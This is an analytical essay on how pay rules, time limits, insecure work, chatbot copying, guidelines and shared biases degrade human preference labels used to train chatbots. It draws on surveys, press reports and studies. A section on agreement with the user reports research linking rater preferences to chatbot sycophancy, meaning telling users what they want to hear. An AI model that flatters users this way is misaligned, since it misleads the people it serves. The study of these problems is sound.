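These rules create pressure at different times. When pay stops at the estimated time, raters work any extra minutes unpaid, so they have reason to hurry from the start. When missing a deadline means losing the whole payment, raters can read carefully for 50 minutes but must then submit something, even if they haven't finished. Under both rules, the pressure is greatest on the longest and hardest items.

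Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two answers of 1,000 words each. At 250 words a minute, the rater can read 1,250 of the 2,000 words and has no time to check a fact. The choice may then depend on the opening paragraphs and the layout. Many raters in the same hurry would rely on these same features, so their errors wouldn't cancel out. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since nobody has published labels from the same raters with and without a time limit.

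Time limits can also change which items receive labels. More than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because they had too little time, and 33% did so frequently every week. If nobody goes back to the skipped items, the finished dataset will contain too few long answers and difficult questions. Agreement between raters may rise because the remaining pairs are easier to judge.

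Vendors competing for contracts also pressure raters to work faster. A worker at the staffing firm Digitive recalled a meeting where the man in charge of rating projects for Google told raters, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because the company hadn't secured the project yet.

Raters who have lost pay for overrunning can reliably report that the rule existed, but not how many labels it spoiled, because they don't see what the labels would have been with more time. The client is better placed to measure this. The AI lab in Bianet's report presumably had labels from before and after it slashed the time per task, but comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the time limit, because the number of people on the project tripled in the same period. A client could isolate the effect at little cost by randomly giving some raters longer limits, but none is known to have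 published such a test.

### Unpaid hours and crowded queues

An advertised rate often covers only part of the time a rater spends working. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. A worker paid the survey's median wage of $15 for the median 29 paid hours earns $435 a week, or $11.76 an hour if they also spend eight unpaid hours waiting. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included unpaid queue time, according to Bianet.

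Raters who have to wait between tasks have a reason to accept questions about subjects they don't know, because skipping one may leave them without work for an hour. This pressure is greater on crowded projects. The communications specialist Bianet interviewed kept refreshing her screen while other people claimed new tasks within seconds.

Crowding also changes who produces the labels. The work goes to whoever is watching the queue and clicks fastest, who isn't necessarily the most careful rater. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers left their computers on and started at 3 a.m. when a good job appeared. Tired raters are likely to make more mistakes, though the survey didn't measure this.

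Training is often unpaid too. In the survey, 26% of all respondents and 56% of independent contractors weren't paid for training time, and 53% of respondents weren't paid for qualification tests. circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a mathematics student who did two hours of unpaid onboarding and an hour-long webinar before starting on Outlier. He had to write problems that a model couldn't solve. If the model solved one quickly, he earned nothing for the time he had spent on it.

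Paying raters to read guidelines and complete a qualification round can cost little. AlpacaFarm paid them $0.50 for two minutes of reading its guidelines, the same hourly rate as for the work itself, and $6 to compare 24 pairs in a qualification round.

Raters who aren't paid to read long guidelines have a reason to learn the task by guessing. If they guess wrong, they may misread the task the same way every time, so showing them the same items again won't reveal the error.

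According to the survey, 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed answers, only 46% said this happened several times a week or more, while 37% said it happened at least once a month.

### Losing the job without a reason

Vendors can remove a rater with little warning. In the survey, 31% of respondents said a company had suspended them at some point, and most of these received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months and had no formal way to appeal, until a manager who knew the worker arranged a return. Outlier sent the student circe describes a message saying it had deactivated his account and couldn't give details of the violation.

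The proofreading experiment suggests that insecurity can make raters more careful. Workers found fewer mistakes when the client removed the risk of rejection, so some fear of losing the payment seems to have made them try harder.

Uncertainty about the standard for earning a bonus may also increase effort. In another part of that experiment, Ho and colleagues promised some workers a bonus for finding five mistakes and others a bonus for finding 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. The article contained 20 mistakes, so the two requirements were almost the same, but workers with the 25% requirement found 1.9 more mistakes. They may have assumed that they needed more than five.

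Only 14% of the surveyed data workers said that the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear. The proofreading result isn't a good reason to keep them unclear, because the proofreaders knew what good work was, even if they didn't know how much of it the client wanted. A rater on a preference project may not know whether the vendor cares most about speed, agreement with a reviewer or the length of written comments. Raters who are afraid of losing the work will rush if they suspect it's speed, or try to guess what the reviewer likes if they suspect it's agreement. Neither kind of effort makes the labels a more accurate record of which answer is better.

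The experiment also lasted minutes, while insecurity on a real project can last months. One AI rater in Bianet's account, on a team of 30, learned by email that the project he had worked on for two years was over. A rater who expects this has less reason to master detailed guidelines. Each dismissal also replaces an experienced rater with someone new to the task. Survey respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, but the survey doesn't show how much experience they lost when they changed projects.

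### Asking a chatbot to do the work

Besides skimming, raters can now finish a task quickly by pasting both answers into a chatbot and copying its verdict on which is better. This takes less effort than reading the answers and can look like careful work.

The early measurements of language model use by crowd workers came from writing tasks. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study had only 44 workers, and the task was unusually easy to hand to a chatbot. In a follow-up on Prolific, the researchers estimated the rate at about 30%, and roughly halved it by asking people not to use language models and by making copying and pasting harder. In 2025 Zhang, Xu and Alvero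 reported that 34% of the Prolific participants they surveyed admitted using AI to help answer open-ended questions.

None of these figures measures how often raters use AI to choose between two answers. Choosing is quicker than writing, so using AI saves less effort, but AI use is also harder for clients to detect.

In September 2026 Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI. The report draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One said that people used AI "all the time" and that vendors had caught "tons" of them in a group of thousands. Another admitted using it and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone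 it confirms has used one. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the report contained no detailed reply from OpenAI.

Reviewers look for unusually fast work, repeated words, and punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many em dashes. An internal guide tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. It bans detection software as unreliable and bars reviewers from using AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the rater, who could use the explanation to hide AI use better next time.

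Because of that secrecy, a rater who naturally writes short, tidy sentences with em dashes can't easily answer an accusation of using AI. Dismissals also don't show how common AI use is, because they leave out AI users whom reviewers missed and may include people who did nothing wrong.

Some managers encourage raters to consult chatbots, though others punish it. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's AI for the vendor GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that when he didn't know something, his instructions were to "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes." Gemini is Google's chatbot, so if a rater uses it to check one of its own answers, it may confirm its own mistake, which will then be recorded as approved by a person.

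### Why a click is hard to check

Reviewers can examine the words and punctuation of written feedback, and sometimes a record of how the rater typed it, but a preference label may be a single click on A or B. Of the signs that OpenAI's reviewers look for, only speed still applies to a click, and a fast click could come from a human picking at random as well as from an AI.

Gold questions and duplicates don't help much in detecting raters who copy a chatbot's choices. A good chatbot will get most obvious pairs right and will often repeat its choice, so a rater who copies it may score better than an attentive human. The client would then estimate an attention rate η close to 1 for someone who had read nothing.

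A client could instead run the same pairs through a chatbot and look for raters who agree with it suspiciously often. If raters who work carefully agree with the chatbot on 70% of pairs, a careful rater would match it on 20 pairs in a row less than once in a thousand tries, so exact copying is easy to spot when the client knows which chatbot the rater used. If the rater copied a different chatbot that agrees with the client's on 80% of pairs, the client would need about 200 pairs to tell the rater from a careful one, with a 5% chance of flagging a careful rater and a 5% chance of missing a copier. If the rater copied only half the labels and chose the rest carefully, the client would need about 860 pairs.

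Even then, a high match rate proves little on its own, because some raters' own preferences are close to the chatbot's choices. Requiring raters to explain their choices would give reviewers more to examine, but raters can have a chatbot write the explanations too.

Copying a chatbot also does more harm than clicking at random. Suppose 60 out of 100 careful raters would choose A over B. If 30 of the 100 click at random instead, the expected result is 57 to 43, still in favour of A. If those 30 all copy a chatbot that prefers B, the expected result is 58 to 42 in favour of B. Copying would also raise agreement on some pairs, so the client might conclude that its raters had become more reliable.

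Cox links AI use by raters to model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when developers train models on text from other models. That concern applies most directly to answers and comments that raters write. When a rater only copies a chatbot's preference, no machine-written text enters the data, but the client has paid a person for a chatbot's judgement, which it could have bought directly for much less.

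### Spam, borrowed accounts and sabotage

Some people join projects with no intention of doing the work. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported, based on internal documents, that Scale AI had struggled with large amounts of spam on work it did for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale disputed the story, saying it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers.

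Both accounts could be partly true, because a vendor can receive a lot of spam and still filter out most of it. The reply doesn't include how much spam the filters missed. The filters are also probably better at catching gibberish than random labels, because a random choice between two answers looks exactly like a sincere one.

Strict recruitment creates an opportunity for another kind of fraud, the lending or selling of approved accounts. Bianet found people asking on Reddit how to get past Mercor's automated interview, so an approved account is worth money to someone who can't get one. The client will then believe, for example, that a doctor in Boston made labels that came from someone else. The person using the account may still label carefully, but the recorded qualifications, language and location would all be wrong. Public evidence doesn't show how often this happens on preference projects.

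Money may not be the motive for deliberately bad labels. The contractor who told Cox about choosing at random or picking the worst answer had worked for various AI companies, so the account doesn't show that this happened at OpenAI. The contractor had felt guilty about the work from the start and, in a fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia, said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". Higher pay or a longer time limit might not stop someone who feels this way.

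Gold questions would catch this contractor both choosing at random and picking the worse answer. Duplicate questions would catch only the random choices, because someone who always picks the worse answer gives the same label both times.

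## Instructions and reviewers

Even careful raters have to learn what the client counts as a good answer. They usually learn this from an entry test, written guidelines, practice items and a reviewer's scores. Raters with low scores get corrections, and those who don't improve lose the work. This training and review makes labels more alike, but it improves them only if the client's standard is sound.

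### From the entry test to removal

Developers choose raters before giving them any guidelines, and their criteria differ. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers, Anthropic looked for good writers, and Nvidia's more recent HelpSteer3 project looked for relevant qualifications. Screening for agreement selects raters who share the researchers' taste as well as raters who are skilled, whereas a chemistry degree suggests that someone can spot a wrong formula, regardless of whether they like long answers.

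Suppose 60 out of 100 applicants like short answers and 40 like warm ones. The entry test has 20 pairs of answers. Ten have an obvious winner, which every applicant picks 90% of the time. The other ten pair a short answer with a warm one, and applicants follow their own taste 90% of the time. The researchers always chose the obvious winner or the short answer, and applicants must match at least 15 of their choices to pass. About 99% of the applicants who like short answers will pass, but fewer than one in a thousand of those who like warm ones will. On pairs of a short and a warm answer, agreement rises from 51% among all applicants to 82% among those who pass, even though those who pass are no more careful. If users' tastes resemble those of the applicants, the labels will almost entirely miss what 40% of users want.

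Real screening may have a much weaker effect. InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with one another slightly less often than the unscreened group did.

The best-known public example of written rater guidelines is Google's manual for people who score search results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of these contractors at about 16,000. Some of their work closely resembles preference labelling. Kirn Gill II, a search rater for Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about comparing the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side, judging how well each met the user's needs and the quality of the pages. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's current rules for chatbot raters comes from leaks, such as the reviewer instructions that IBTimes Australia relays.

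Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who rated Google's AI for the vendor GlobalLogic, had less than a week of training. She was one of ten current and former employees Varsha Bansal interviewed for a Guardian investigation, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted on casilli.fr in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Another GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers they saw each day.

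Reviewers then compare the rater's work with the standard. One Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer who lacked it had marked down an answer. Managers discouraged appeals and advised workers to raise their average by completing more good tasks. That advice makes sense for a worker who needs a better score, but it leaves the disputed label as the reviewer wanted it.

Raters can also correct one another. One of Bansal's interviewees used the guidelines to choose between two chatbot answers, and other raters then judged the same pairs. When their ratings differed, they held a "consensus meeting", in which she said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the label. Casilli told Bansal that working together can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result.

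A client could look for this by keeping the labels from before each meeting and recording who changed theirs. If two raters are equally persuasive, the chance that one of them wins at least 17 of 20 disputes is about 1 in 400. A lopsided record doesn't prove bullying, because the winner may read more carefully. To find out which, the client would need someone outside the meeting to judge the disputed comparisons without seeing either rater's label.

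### Uniform labels and a bad rule

Critics argue that this process makes labels uniform but not necessarily valid. Raters keep their work by matching reviewers, who keep theirs by matching the client. Nobody gets paid for reporting a bad rule, so labels will converge on the client's rule even when it gives the wrong result.

Suppose the guidelines require raters to prefer the more complete answer. In the sourdough example, that is answer B, which gives bad advice about salt. A rater who picks A because of B's bad advice loses points at review and picks B the next time. Agreement rises toward 100% as the labels increasingly favor the answer with the bad advice.

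The fieldwork behind this argument mostly concerns image labelling. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two firms in 2019. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighborhoods. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers watched projects for several weeks and did 24 interviews, including some with managers at firms in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labels.

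People at both firms and the outside managers all defined quality in similar terms, as doing what the client expects. In Buenos Aires, a labeller with a question asked a reviewer, who could take it to a team leader, then to quality control and finally to the client. Workers rarely settled questions by comparing their own judgements. One reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation until the client rejected the work, and then deciding she had been wrong all along.

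A project in Sofia shows that people can confidently apply a doubtful standard. Workers sorted faces in phone photographs by sex, age band and seven ethnic labels. They found this easy, and the worker who managed the project said nobody had asked him a question. He showed the researchers how he zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes to decide whether they were over 65. Two workers using this method could agree on every face and still get many ages wrong.

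Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, extended the research to three platforms with workers in Venezuela. They analysed 210 instruction documents and drew on 55 interviews from 2019 to 2021, most of them with workers. Some documents contained threats to ban workers and withhold their pay for poor work. One worker explained that a demand to kick Latinos out wouldn't count as hateful by the client's standard, although a Latino would read it differently. His knowledge of how a Latino would read the demand was relevant, but using it would have lowered his score.

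Miceli and Posada report that all three platforms scored workers by repeating items, comparing labels with known answers and treating the most common answer as correct. Their evidence for the third method comes from workers' accounts and earlier observations of Mechanical Turk. Workers shared guides to help one another stay close to the majority, so the majority answer no longer reflected independent judgements.

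Reporting a problem could be risky. A worker on one platform said that asking anything in its official chat channel could get a person banned. Workers used Facebook and WhatsApp to warn one another to avoid tasks with errors, which protected their scores but did not alert the client to the errors. One platform did invite comments, however, and the Argentine firm sent clients monthly reports that listed problems. Some clients insisted on receiving these reports but never read them.

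The two studies provide less independent evidence than their combined size suggests, because several interviewees appear in both under the same code names. Miceli and Posada also found their Venezuelan interviewees through online worker groups, whose members may share guides more than other workers do. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) describes a small literature on the region, limited to Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, so there is little other research to compare the studies with. The work most like preference labelling was on a platform where some tasks involved choosing the better of two lists of search suggestions, and only six of the interviewed workers used that platform.

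Accounts from chatbot raters support the claim that raters benefit from agreeing with their reviewers. These accounts provide much less evidence about how vendors reward reviewers on preference projects, because raters see only how reviewers treat them.

### The client's right to set the standard

One reply is that a developer may decide what counts as a good answer. If OpenAI doesn't want ChatGPT to claim it has worked as a chef, a rater who likes such claims should still mark them down. The label is meant to record whether the answer fits the product, and the developer is best placed to judge that.

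Shared rules also remove confusion. In Buenos Aires, Miceli and colleagues watched a team invent its own categories for vehicles entering a gas station. The team couldn't decide whether an SUV was a car or whether ambulances needed a separate class, and some workers found the freedom overwhelming. A client's ruling on SUVs would not have made the labels less valid, since either choice would do if everyone followed it. Miceli and colleagues accept that instructions orient workers and that standards aren't harmful in themselves, but they object to standards guided only by profit.

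This reply works for tone and product policy, where the client decides what the right answer is. It doesn't work for facts, because a guideline that extra salt helps dough rise is false even if the client wrote it. It also doesn't work when the client wants labels that predict users' choices. The client's rule is then a guess about what users like, and raters can follow it perfectly even if it's wrong.

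The process therefore can't show whether a rule is good, though its labels may still be valid. To test the rule, a client could give a sample of pairs to people who have never seen the guidelines. They should be users if the label is meant to predict what users like, and specialists if it is meant to record accuracy. If raters follow the rule on 95% of pairs but users choose the answer it favors on only 55%, training raters more won't make the labels better at predicting what users like.

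### When the guideline changes

In April 2025 GlobalLogic gave raters new safety guidelines for Google's AI, according to the Guardian investigation on casilli.fr. Repeating a user's hate speech, sexual material or lies no longer counted as a safety violation, provided the chatbot hadn't produced the content itself. Rachael Sawyer, who had rated Google's AI since March 2024, said answers that had broken the rules a year earlier were now "perfectly permissible". Google replied that its policies on hate speech had not changed. But in December 2024 it had added an exception to its prohibited-use policy for cases where public benefits substantially outweigh the harm. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can change how raters apply a policy without changing its general position on hate speech.

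Raters might compare pairs of answers to users who want help with a sentence that contains a slur, where one answer repeats the slur and the other paraphrases it. If raters prefer the paraphrase 90% of the time under the old guidelines and 30% under the new ones, and half the labels come from each period, the combined figure is 60%. That looks like a mild preference for the paraphrase, but raters strongly preferred it under the old guidelines and mostly preferred the answer that repeats the slur under the new ones.

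The change would also disrupt the checks on raters. A label from before the change and one from after it would match only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. A careful rater who saw the same pair in both periods could therefore appear to be guessing. The platforms that Miceli and Posada studied treated a changed answer to a repeated item as spam, so a similar system could penalize raters for following an update. Raters would also be penalized on gold questions if nobody revised the answers to those questions. A chatbot tested in both periods could also seem to have become safer even if the model had not changed.

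Labels made before a change in the instructions are sometimes faulty. In one street-scene labelling project, a client's instructions covered pedestrians sitting on the ground or on benches but didn't mention people lying down until an update added a label for them. The client would then have to find the earlier images that showed people lying down and relabel them, because marking those images as older work wouldn't correct their labels.

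To detect such effects, a client needs to record, with every label, the version of the guidelines and the date the rater opened it. The Argentine firm already kept a log of changes to instructions, partly so that it could prove to an unhappy client that it had followed orders. A client could use a similar log to separate labels made before and after a change.

The client should also have raters rejudge a random sample of old pairs under the new guidelines. If the share choosing one type of answer fell from 90% to 80%, about 270 labels under each version of the guidelines would be enough to detect the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing it. Other raters should rejudge a similar sample under the old guidelines, because people's choices can drift even when the rules stay the same.

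Frequent revisions make this much harder. An AI fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of bad or unusable work. One worker is unlikely to see enough rejected work to estimate that percentage, but can reliably report the revisions. If a version of the instructions lasts only a day, raters may produce too few labels under it to compare with the next, and some will still be using the previous version.

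### Raters who may not skip

Until December 2024, raters of Google's Gemini chatbot were told to skip prompts if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics, according to a TechCrunch report on the internal guidance relayed in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. They were then told not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if the prompt contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

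One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to "someone better". Google answered that raters also judge style and format, and that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters were to rate only what they understood. It pointed to a newly released benchmark for checking factual accuracy. It also said that ratings "do not directly impact" its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. Even if nobody trains Gemini on these labels, bad ones could still lead Google to misjudge Gemini's quality.

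Google's defence is reasonable if raters score layout and accuracy separately and their notes stay attached to the scores, but much weaker if they must choose one answer overall. Suppose two answers give different doses for a medicine, and the wrong one has the tidier layout. One rater in five knows the subject and picks the right answer 95% of the time. The others go by layout and pick the wrong answer 70% of the time. If everyone who doesn't know the subject skips the pair, 95% of the labels are right. If nobody skips, only 43% are right, so the majority favours the wrong dose.

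Practice may also have differed from the written rule. A GlobalLogic rater told Bansal in 2025 that he had recently received questions on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he knew nothing about, and that he was instructed to check the answers' accuracy. His account conflicts with Google's description of raters judging only what they understand, though it doesn't show how common such instructions were.

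Skipping had drawbacks too. Skipped specialist prompts stay unlabeled unless a qualified rater picks them up, and the public accounts don't show how often one did. Raters could also claim a lack of expertise to avoid long tasks with short time limits. And the old rule relied on raters to recognize the limits of their knowledge, because a confident rater would have no reason to skip a prompt. One rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a chatbot's claim that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, was "completely false". Yet in its 2013 treatment guideline, the American Academy of Neurology judged a ginkgo extract probably effective for the condition.

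A simple comparison of labels from before and after December 2024 would be misleading. Non-experts were already judging answers about medication doses and state laws when the chatbot was called Bard, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by OSnews. Time limits also changed. One rater told Bansal that hers had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15.

Google could measure the effect of the ban on skipping if it had recorded every skipped prompt, its subject and whether someone else later rated it. It would also need each rater's field of expertise, separate scores for accuracy and style, and searchable notes about missing expertise. Specialists could then judge a random sample of prompts from before and after the ban without seeing the raters' labels. If accuracy fell on medical prompts but held steady on everyday ones, the ban would be a more likely explanation than shorter time limits. The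 specialists should also check labels without a note, because a rater who fears looking unqualified may leave it out.

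## Biases that many raters share

When raters disagree, a client can collect three or five labels on each pair and use the majority label. This reduces random error but makes shared errors worse. It would have done so with the raters who chose the response with the wrong medicine dose because its layout was tidier.

### What a majority vote can't correct

If each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring the worse answer, a majority vote of three raters is wrong 65% of the time. This is the chance that all three are wrong (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With five raters, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, and with 101 raters, about 98% of the time.

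Most raters are right on most pairs across a whole project, but they may still be wrong 60% of the time on pairs where the worse answer is longer. Majority voting then makes the labels on those pairs less accurate, even though it improves the others.

Raters can also make the same mistakes as one another without being wrong most of the time. The correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if one rater's mistake doesn't help to predict another's, and 1 if raters are always wrong together. If two raters are each wrong on 30% of pairs, both are wrong on 9% of pairs when ρ is 0 and on 11.1% when ρ is 0.1. Few clients would notice the difference, but it greatly reduces what a large group of raters is worth. If every two of n raters have the same correlation, together they carry as much information as this number of independent raters:

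n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, 100 raters provide as much information as 100 / 10.9, or about nine, independent raters. They can estimate the share of people who prefer an answer to within about 32 percentage points, compared with 10 for 100 independent raters. Even a million raters would be equivalent to slightly fewer than ten independent ones.

Recruiting raters from separate groups helps if the correlation comes from something the members of each group share, such as a trainer. Ten unconnected groups of ten raters give about as much information as 53 independent raters. Separate groups don't help with a bias that every group has, because that bias shifts the overall average.

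*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that nobody has directly measured ρ among RLHF raters, and uses 0.1 as an illustration. There is some evidence from OpenAI's early summarization project that ρ isn't zero. Individual raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time. If the raters had made independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, the majority would have agreed 81% of the time. The raters probably tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, though the researchers' own inconsistency may explain some of the shortfall.

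### Length and layout

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most informative recent test of length bias, recruited 51 practicing attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. They compared documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted for 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause, under hidden instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. In 1,530 comparisons, the attorneys chose the document intended to be better about 67% of the time.

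The better documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer. Returning lawyers judged 300 of these rewritten pairs. The researchers estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that applies to the whole study, length contributed about 11 of the 17 points above 50%, and everything else contributed about 6. The lawyers would then choose the better document only about 45% of the time when it was shorter.

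This estimate assumes that the excellent document gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter, and that the rewriting doesn't change the effect of the other differences between the documents. The second assumption is doubtful because a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, which lawyers have good reason to want. Yang and colleagues accept that length may be part of quality here and don't treat the whole effect as bias.

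Time pressure seems unlikely to explain the lawyers' choices. Yang and colleagues suggested a maximum of 20 minutes per comparison, but the median lawyer took less than two. They think some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer document. If so, people can rely on length even without a tight deadline. The study didn't test whether a deadline would make them do it more.

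Other recent results disagree about how much length matters. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer. They also tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria, whether the case descriptions were short or long. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and length alone couldn't distinguish them.

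These results may be compatible. Raters don't need length to choose between two answers when one is plainly wrong or off topic, so a dataset with many such pairs will show a small average effect of length. The legal documents came from a single model and differed in subtler ways, such as nuance and precision. Length may influence raters most when they have little else to go on, and those are also the pairs for which a client most needs a person's judgment.

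Replacing human raters with AI judges wouldn't remove the preference for length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, the models often picked a winner where human raters had called a tie, and 68.7% of those picks were the longer answer.

The effect of layout is harder to isolate because bullet points usually come with more text. Raters also don't all react to layout the same way, since it contributed to many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, lists emojis, formatting and a conversational style among the features that may sway users' votes, but presents them as risks rather than measured effects.

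### Confident tone

A rater who can't check a fact may judge it by how confident the answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. One group of Prolific workers scored the answers for quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

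The workers overlooked factual errors in general, but more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, but the workers reported more in the cautious ones. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though this doesn't show which caused the other, since good answers may sound more assured.

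The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own checks, and they acknowledge that the checks weren't strictly unbiased. The models, which included Llama 2, are also several generations old. Repeating the study with current models would be useful because their mistakes may be harder to spot.

Random clicking doesn't explain the result well. In an earlier round with a similar setup, some pairs included an answer to a completely different prompt, and workers scored that answer lower more than 97% of the time. But this check, like an obvious gold question, doesn't rule out skimming.

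Workers also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of what the prompt had asked. A bad overall impression of an answer apparently lowered its factuality rating too. A client that asks raters to score accuracy separately therefore can't assume that tone won't affect the accuracy score.

Measuring agreement between workers wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Their agreement on factual errors in the earlier round, corrected for chance, was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good.

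Hosking and colleagues didn't vary the time allowed, so their study doesn't show whether a short time limit makes this bias worse. It plausibly could, because checking a claim takes much longer than noticing a confident tone.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in Anthropic's early helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a formula to predict the raters' choices from these features.

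All else equal, no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

In a second experiment, crowd workers read a message from someone who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. The workers, who had no internet access, chose between an answer that corrected the person and a persuasive one that agreed, which the researchers had selected from 4,096 attempts. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. This experiment measures persuasion more than flattery, because the workers were judging answers to someone else.

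Neither result shows how often raters reward agreement that the user doesn't deserve. Most people would want a chatbot to agree with them when they are right. To address this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model assess the user's claim as well as the answers. The model placed each answer on a seven-step scale, with strong challenge at one end and explicit validation at the other. On 299 test examples, its judgment of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92% of the time.

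The researchers applied this method to three public datasets. The "gap" in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowd workers imagining they were the user | Real users | Raters in five countries |
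| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all comparisons | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference is modest, and some of it is justified. In Anthropic's data, it was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones.

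The 23.4-point gap for Chatbot Arena is the most worrying. Its voters often preferred validation when a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. They wrote the prompts themselves, so the chatbot was agreeing with them, while Anthropic's crowd workers only imagined being the user. That would explain the difference, but the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them. Some categories may have little more than 100 comparisons, and at that size chance alone would typically move a gap by 5 to 7 points, so the −2.3 for Community Alignment could easily be noise.

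Arena's voters were unpaid and had no quota or supervisor, so the conditions of paid work can't have caused their preference for agreement. Those conditions might still strengthen the same preference in paid raters, but we can't tell from the table because none of its datasets compares raters under different conditions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that agreement pressure depends on who judges, what examples they see and what they are asked to do. That seems right, and it suggests changes clients could make, such as collecting more pairs in which the user is mistaken and checking whether raters prefer the response that corrects the user.

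### Order on the screen

AI judges favor whichever answer comes first. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges saw each pair in both orders and leaned toward the first position on every criterion and in every language. When they judged overall quality, they picked the first position both times in 16.4% of comparisons and the second position both times in 5.4%. Much less published evidence exists on whether human raters do the same.

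Order bias is the easiest of these biases to neutralize. Suppose 70% of raters would prefer answer A, but one label in ten goes to the left-hand answer regardless of content. If A is always on the left, it gets 73% of the labels, and if it is always on the right, it gets 63%. If the platform puts A on each side half the time, A gets 68%. The bias then acts like random clicking and can't change which answer wins.

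A client that randomizes the order can also measure the bias from its existing labels by counting how often raters choose each side. If they choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time, about 1,100 labels are enough to detect the bias with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing it.

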